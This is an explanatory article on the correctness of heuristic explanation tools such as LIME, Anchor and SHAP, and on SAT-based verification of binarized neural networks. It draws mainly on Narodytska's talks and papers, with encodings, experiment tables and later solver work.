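Most people who want an explanation use faster heuristic tools that probe the model with inputs similar to the one in question. LIME fits a simple model to the answers, SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit, and Anchor looks for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The IJCAI slides showed how often their explanations were incorrect on five data sets:

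| Data set | Task | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | predict income above $50,000 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| lending | predict bad loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| recidivism | predict reoffending | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| compas | predict reoffending | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| german | predict credit risk | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

The LIME and Anchor figures come from *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019). The SHAP figures appear in Ignatiev's 2020 overview, *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, so the table isn't evidence about neural networks.

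The researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the listed feature values guarantee the prediction. A solver searched the entire input space for a counterexample, and the explanation was incorrect if it found one. If it found none but a feature could be removed without losing the guarantee, they called the explanation redundant. They counted only the rest as correct. On the adult data, this was 30.8% of LIME's explanations, 17.9% of Anchor's and 19.1% of SHAP's.

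Some counterexamples are ordinary. In a small data set about animals, Anchor's explanation for why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile was that it had no hair, teeth or fins and produced no milk. A toad in the same data set also fits that description, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

Still, the test is harsh, because LIME and SHAP only rank or weight features, with no guarantee attached to the top few, and Anchor's rules are only meant to hold most of the time. A fairer test of Anchor measures how often its rules hold. Ignatiev reports one from work with Narodytska, this time on binarized networks. For rules that Anchor estimated to be about 99% reliable, approximate counting over the whole input space gave averages of 67% on the adult data, 87% on lending and 75% on recidivism. When the researchers counted only inputs reasonably close to the original, the figures rose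 to 81%, 92% and 80%. The counting method's guaranteed error margin was wide, though it is usually much more accurate in practice. Anchor does seem to overestimate how reliable its rules are, but by much less than the table suggests.

Both tests also count inputs that could never occur, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues extracted rules like "a husband is married" from the data and had the solver ignore inputs that break them. They found that this may significantly improve the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchor. It also shortened abductive explanations. For boosted trees on the adult data, the average size of the smallest explanation fell from 5.02 features to 2.84.

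However, the guarantee now holds only where the extracted rules are correct. On average, these rules were over 99% accurate on data held back for testing, but a rule that fits every past case can still fail on a new one. Yu and colleagues therefore included a way to list the rules behind each explanation, so that users can reject any rule they doubt.

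## How does the method in her own talks verify a binarized network?

Narodytska gave at least four talks on verifying a binarized network by translating it into a logical formula and having a SAT solver search it for a counterexample. *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* (Narodytska, 2018) described the approach in IJCAI's early-career track. That August she presented the same approach to specialists in SAT solving at the Banff International Research Station in Canada, with slides titled *Formal Analysis of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*. Her talk at the University of Waterloo's *Machine Learning+Security+Verification Workshop 2019* was about training networks that are easier to verify. At LMML, a 2022 workshop on logic and machine learning, she spoke on the challenges and opportunities of verifying binarized networks.

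*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives the method in full. Engineers like binarized networks for phones and embedded devices because each weight takes up one bit and the arithmetic is fast. The networks are also useful for verification because +1 and -1 can stand for true and false.

### From a neuron to a count

A binarized network is a chain of blocks. Each neuron in a block multiplies its inputs, all +1 or -1, by weights that are also +1 or -1, then adds up the products and a bias. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the sum, using numbers fixed during training. Finally, the sign function returns +1 if the result is zero or more, and -1 otherwise.

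The intermediate values are real numbers, which a SAT solver can't handle. Narodytska called it the key insight to treat the steps together instead of one at a time. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs $x_j$, weights $a_j$ and bias $b$, and batch normalisation turns its sum $y$ into $\alpha(y-\mu)/\sigma + \gamma$, with $\sigma$ positive. If $\alpha$ is also positive, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when

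$$\sum_j a_j x_j \;\ge\; \mu - b - \frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

The left side is always a whole number, so rounding the right side up to a whole number $C$ changes nothing. Each product $a_j x_j$ is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and -1 if it doesn't. If $k$ inputs agree, the sum is $k - (n-k) = 2k - n$, and the condition becomes

$$k \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{C+n}{2} \right\rceil.$$

The whole neuron is now a threshold on a count of agreeing inputs. (If $\alpha$ is negative, the neuron outputs +1 when the count is low enough.)

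Suppose a neuron has weights (+1, -1, +1) and bias -0.5, and batch normalisation leaves the sum unchanged. Then $C = 1$ and the threshold is 2. If +1 means true, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of $x_1$, not-$x_2$ and $x_3$ hold. All three hold for the input (+1, -1, +1). The neuron is robust to one flip at this input, because two conditions still hold whichever value is flipped. Flipping any two values leaves only one condition true, which changes the output to -1.

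This translation is exact, so it avoids the rounding errors that affect verifiers for ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can exploit those errors to build adversarial inputs for networks that a verifier has certified as robust.

### From counts to one formula

SAT solvers work on clauses, which are lists of alternatives where at least one must hold. The example neuron needs six clauses. Three make the output true whenever two of the conditions hold, and the other three make it false whenever two of them fail. Listing combinations this way is infeasible for larger neurons, since a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about $10^{29}$ clauses in each direction.

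Narodytska and her co-authors used a sequential counter instead, which keeps a running total. Call the conditions $l_1, \ldots, l_n$, and let $r_{i,j}$ be true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ conditions hold. Then

$$r_{i,j} \;\Leftrightarrow\; r_{i-1,j} \,\vee\, (l_i \wedge r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

Either the total had already reached $j$, or it was at least $j-1$ and condition $i$ added one. For the neuron with 100 inputs, this takes about 5,000 extra variables and a few clauses for each.

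Each block's output variables are also the next block's input variables, which joins the blocks into one formula. The last block computes a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. Comparing two scores can also be done by counting, so the same encoding works there.

Checking robustness requires two more conditions. Every pixel of the altered picture must be a valid shade within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the correct label must not have the highest score. Any solution is then an adversarial picture, which is a counterexample to robustness. Cheng, the co-founder of FoMLAS, and two colleagues independently developed another SAT encoding at about the same time.

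A solver can take the whole formula at once, but Narodytska and colleagues also tried a counterexample-guided search that splits the formula after the first block. The solver picks an allowed perturbation, computes the first block's outputs, and checks whether the remaining blocks could turn them into a wrong label. If not, it finds a subset of those outputs that is enough to prevent a wrong label, and rules out every output pattern with those values for the rest of the search. If the first block has 200 neurons and 30 of their outputs are enough, one failed attempt eliminates $2^{170}$ patterns. The search stops when it finds an adversarial image or runs out of allowed perturbations.

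### The 2018 experiments

Each test network had about 198,000 weights and four blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by an output block. The network trained on ordinary MNIST digits reached 95.7% accuracy. Another, trained on digits rotated by random angles, reached 71%, and a third, trained on digits with patches of photographs behind them, reached 70%.

For each data set, the researchers picked 200 test pictures that the network had classified correctly and gave each method 300 seconds per picture. The table shows how many pictures each method settled, either by finding an adversarial version or by proving that none exists.

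| Data set | $\varepsilon$ (shades) | SAT | Integer programming | Guided SAT search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 130 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 148 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 165 | 188 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 125 | 197 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 155 | 198 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 170 | 198 |
| Photo background | 1 | 191 | 143 | 191 |
| Photo background | 3 | 107 | 67 | 119 |
| Photo background | 5 | 104 | 70 | 116 |

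Both SAT methods beat integer programming in every row of the table. On MNIST, guided search took less than half as long as plain SAT on the images it settled, but it settled slightly fewer images.

Settling a picture often means finding an adversarial version of it. With photo backgrounds and a change of one shade, guided search proved the network robust on 138 pictures. At five shades, it proved this for only four, found adversarial versions of 112, and ran out of time on the other 84, so the true number of robust pictures could be anywhere from 4 to 88.

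The set-up also made the problem easier, because two extra layers at the front of the network turned each grey pixel into +1 or -1. A change of a few shades mattered only if it took a pixel across its cut-off. The average formula still had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. Narodytska wrote on her closing slide in Banff that "scalability remains the main issue".

### Training a network to suit the solver

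A year later, in *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, her slides for the Waterloo talk, Narodytska put the limit for SAT-based verification at under 200,000 parameters, and only for very small perturbations. She attributed this to two features of each neuron. It has many inputs, because no weight can be zero, and counting them takes many variables. Its rule is also an "if and only if" condition, from which a solver can infer little.

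The example neuron shows the second problem. Suppose the solver has set $x_1$ to false. If the output were known to be true, the solver could infer that $x_2$ is false and $x_3$ is true, since two of the three conditions must hold. Without the output, it can infer nothing and has to keep guessing values.

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, changed the training to ease both problems. They allowed weights of zero as well as +1 and -1, which removes inputs from the count. If the second and third weights of the example neuron became zero, it could simply copy $x_1$. They also tried an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights and so pushes more of them to zero. They also adapted Xiao and colleagues' technique for keeping a unit's incoming sum on one side of zero, which fixed the outputs of about 40% of neurons on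 average.

They used larger networks this time, with 623,000 weights, and gave the solver 100 seconds per picture. The solver failed on the ordinary binarized networks, mostly because it ran out of memory. When weights could be zero, it reached an answer for at least 95% of the pictures in all but one of the settings tested. Stable signs made the solver another three to six times faster.

With all three changes, the MNIST network kept 20,000 non-zero weights, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.5% to 95.2%. The network for digits with photo backgrounds kept 34,000, and its accuracy rose from 74.3% to 80.0%. That network may originally have had more weights than it could use well.

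A network that is easier to verify can be less robust. On MNIST with changes of up to five shades, the solver found adversarial versions of 13 pictures out of 100 for the network trained with zero weights and the L1 penalty. When the researchers added stable signs, which made verification faster, the solver found 43.

### Faster solvers and what binarization costs

Jia and Rinard made much larger gains by changing the solver as well. Their solver, MiniSatCS, works with counts directly, without turning them into clauses. It tallies how many conditions are already true or false and draws conclusions as soon as they follow from the tally. This alone made verification over a hundred times faster.

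Jia and Rinard also found a weakness in the 2020 training method. In networks with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across a picture, most of the zeros ended up in one large later layer. They gave each weight a separate on-off switch that training could adjust, which spread the zeros more evenly. In one MNIST test with a small network, the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002, while accuracy dropped by a quarter of a percentage point. For larger networks they also penalised high thresholds, because a solver can determine sooner whether a count reaches a low one.

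They then compared their binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same shape that Xiao and colleagues had trained and verified. The table gives the results for the larger of two designs. "Verified" is the share of test pictures that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Here $\varepsilon$ is now a fraction of the full range from black to white.

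| Task | Binarized: accuracy | Verified | Time per picture | Real-valued: accuracy | Verified | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 s |

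The difference in speed is very large, but the binarized networks' lead in the second and fourth rows may not be real. The verifier for the real-valued networks timed out on 24.1% of pictures in the second row and 5.4% in the fourth. If the real-valued networks were robust on all of these pictures, they would lead in every row.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, say that binarized networks tend to perform slightly worse than full-precision ones. The MNIST rows fit this, with a gap of about one point. The gap reaches 14 points on CIFAR-10, but binarization may not explain all of it because the two groups trained their networks differently. The binarized CIFAR-10 network is wrong about half the time, so it is hard to recommend for safety-critical work even if one can verify it quickly.

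MiniSatCS also didn't produce proofs that another program could check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that, like MiniSatCS, handles counts directly, along with a proof checker that is itself formally verified. The solver settled all 125 robustness queries that had no counterexample, and the checker confirmed 124 of them. The best rival combination of solver and checker managed 77. While building the checker, they found a bug that made their solver draw wrong conclusions and would have been hard to catch with ordinary testing.

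Scalability is still a problem. Yang and colleagues say existing logic-based methods are limited to "toy-sized" binarized networks with hundreds of neurons, although they credit the approach in MiniSatCS with handling thousands. Narodytska's 2018 judgement has held up fairly well, even though the networks her solver could not handle are now easy to verify.

### Looking beyond robustness

She also concluded in Banff that "we need to look beyond robustness", the property that most papers in the field studied. A network that labels every picture a 4 is perfectly robust, since its answer never changes. The 2018 experiments avoided this problem by requiring the correct label, but that leaves out the 29% of rotated digits that the network already misclassified.

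Narodytska called global robustness, which must hold at every valid input, challenging to verify. If every possible picture counts as valid, no useful classifier is globally robust. One can turn any picture of a 3 into any picture of an 8 in at most 255 steps, each changing every pixel by at most one shade, and the label must change at some step. A sensible global property has to leave out ambiguous pictures, so one still has to describe the allowed inputs, which is difficult.

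One alternative is to ask how many of the allowed inputs are adversarial. Yang and colleagues argue that because training is statistical, we should expect some to exist, so we may learn little from a yes-or-no answer. In their benchmark, 835 of the 960 queries had a counterexample. Their counting tool produced certified estimates for 827 queries, guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. The 2020 experiments had used similar counting on pictures with at least one adversarial version. Among those the counter could finish, an average of 4% to 7% of the allowed inputs were adversarial on MNIST, and 16% or 17% with photo backgrounds. These figures are useful if the danger is random noise, but much less reassuring if someone is deliberately looking for adversarial inputs.

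Narodytska named two other properties, network equivalence and invertibility. To check equivalence, one encodes both networks with the same input variables and uses the solver to look for an input on which their outputs differ. The example neuron and its simplified version, which copies $x_1$, are not equivalent. For the input (+1, +1, -1), only one of the three conditions holds, so the original outputs -1 while the simplified version outputs +1. The 2018 paper gives this encoding for whole networks but reports experiments only on robustness. Equivalence is probably harder to prove because the solver has to consider every valid picture, instead of only those close to a given picture.

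Invertibility means finding an input that produces a chosen output. Narodytska and her co-authors tried this on a binarized network that used a black-and-white image of a porous material's structure to estimate how substances spread through it. Integer programming and SMT solvers constructed images of 16 by 16 pixels that the network mapped to the desired physical values. The researchers had to add conditions on the image because many solutions would otherwise have been meaningless noise. The network only approximated a program that solves the physical equations, so an engineer would still have to run that program on the new design.
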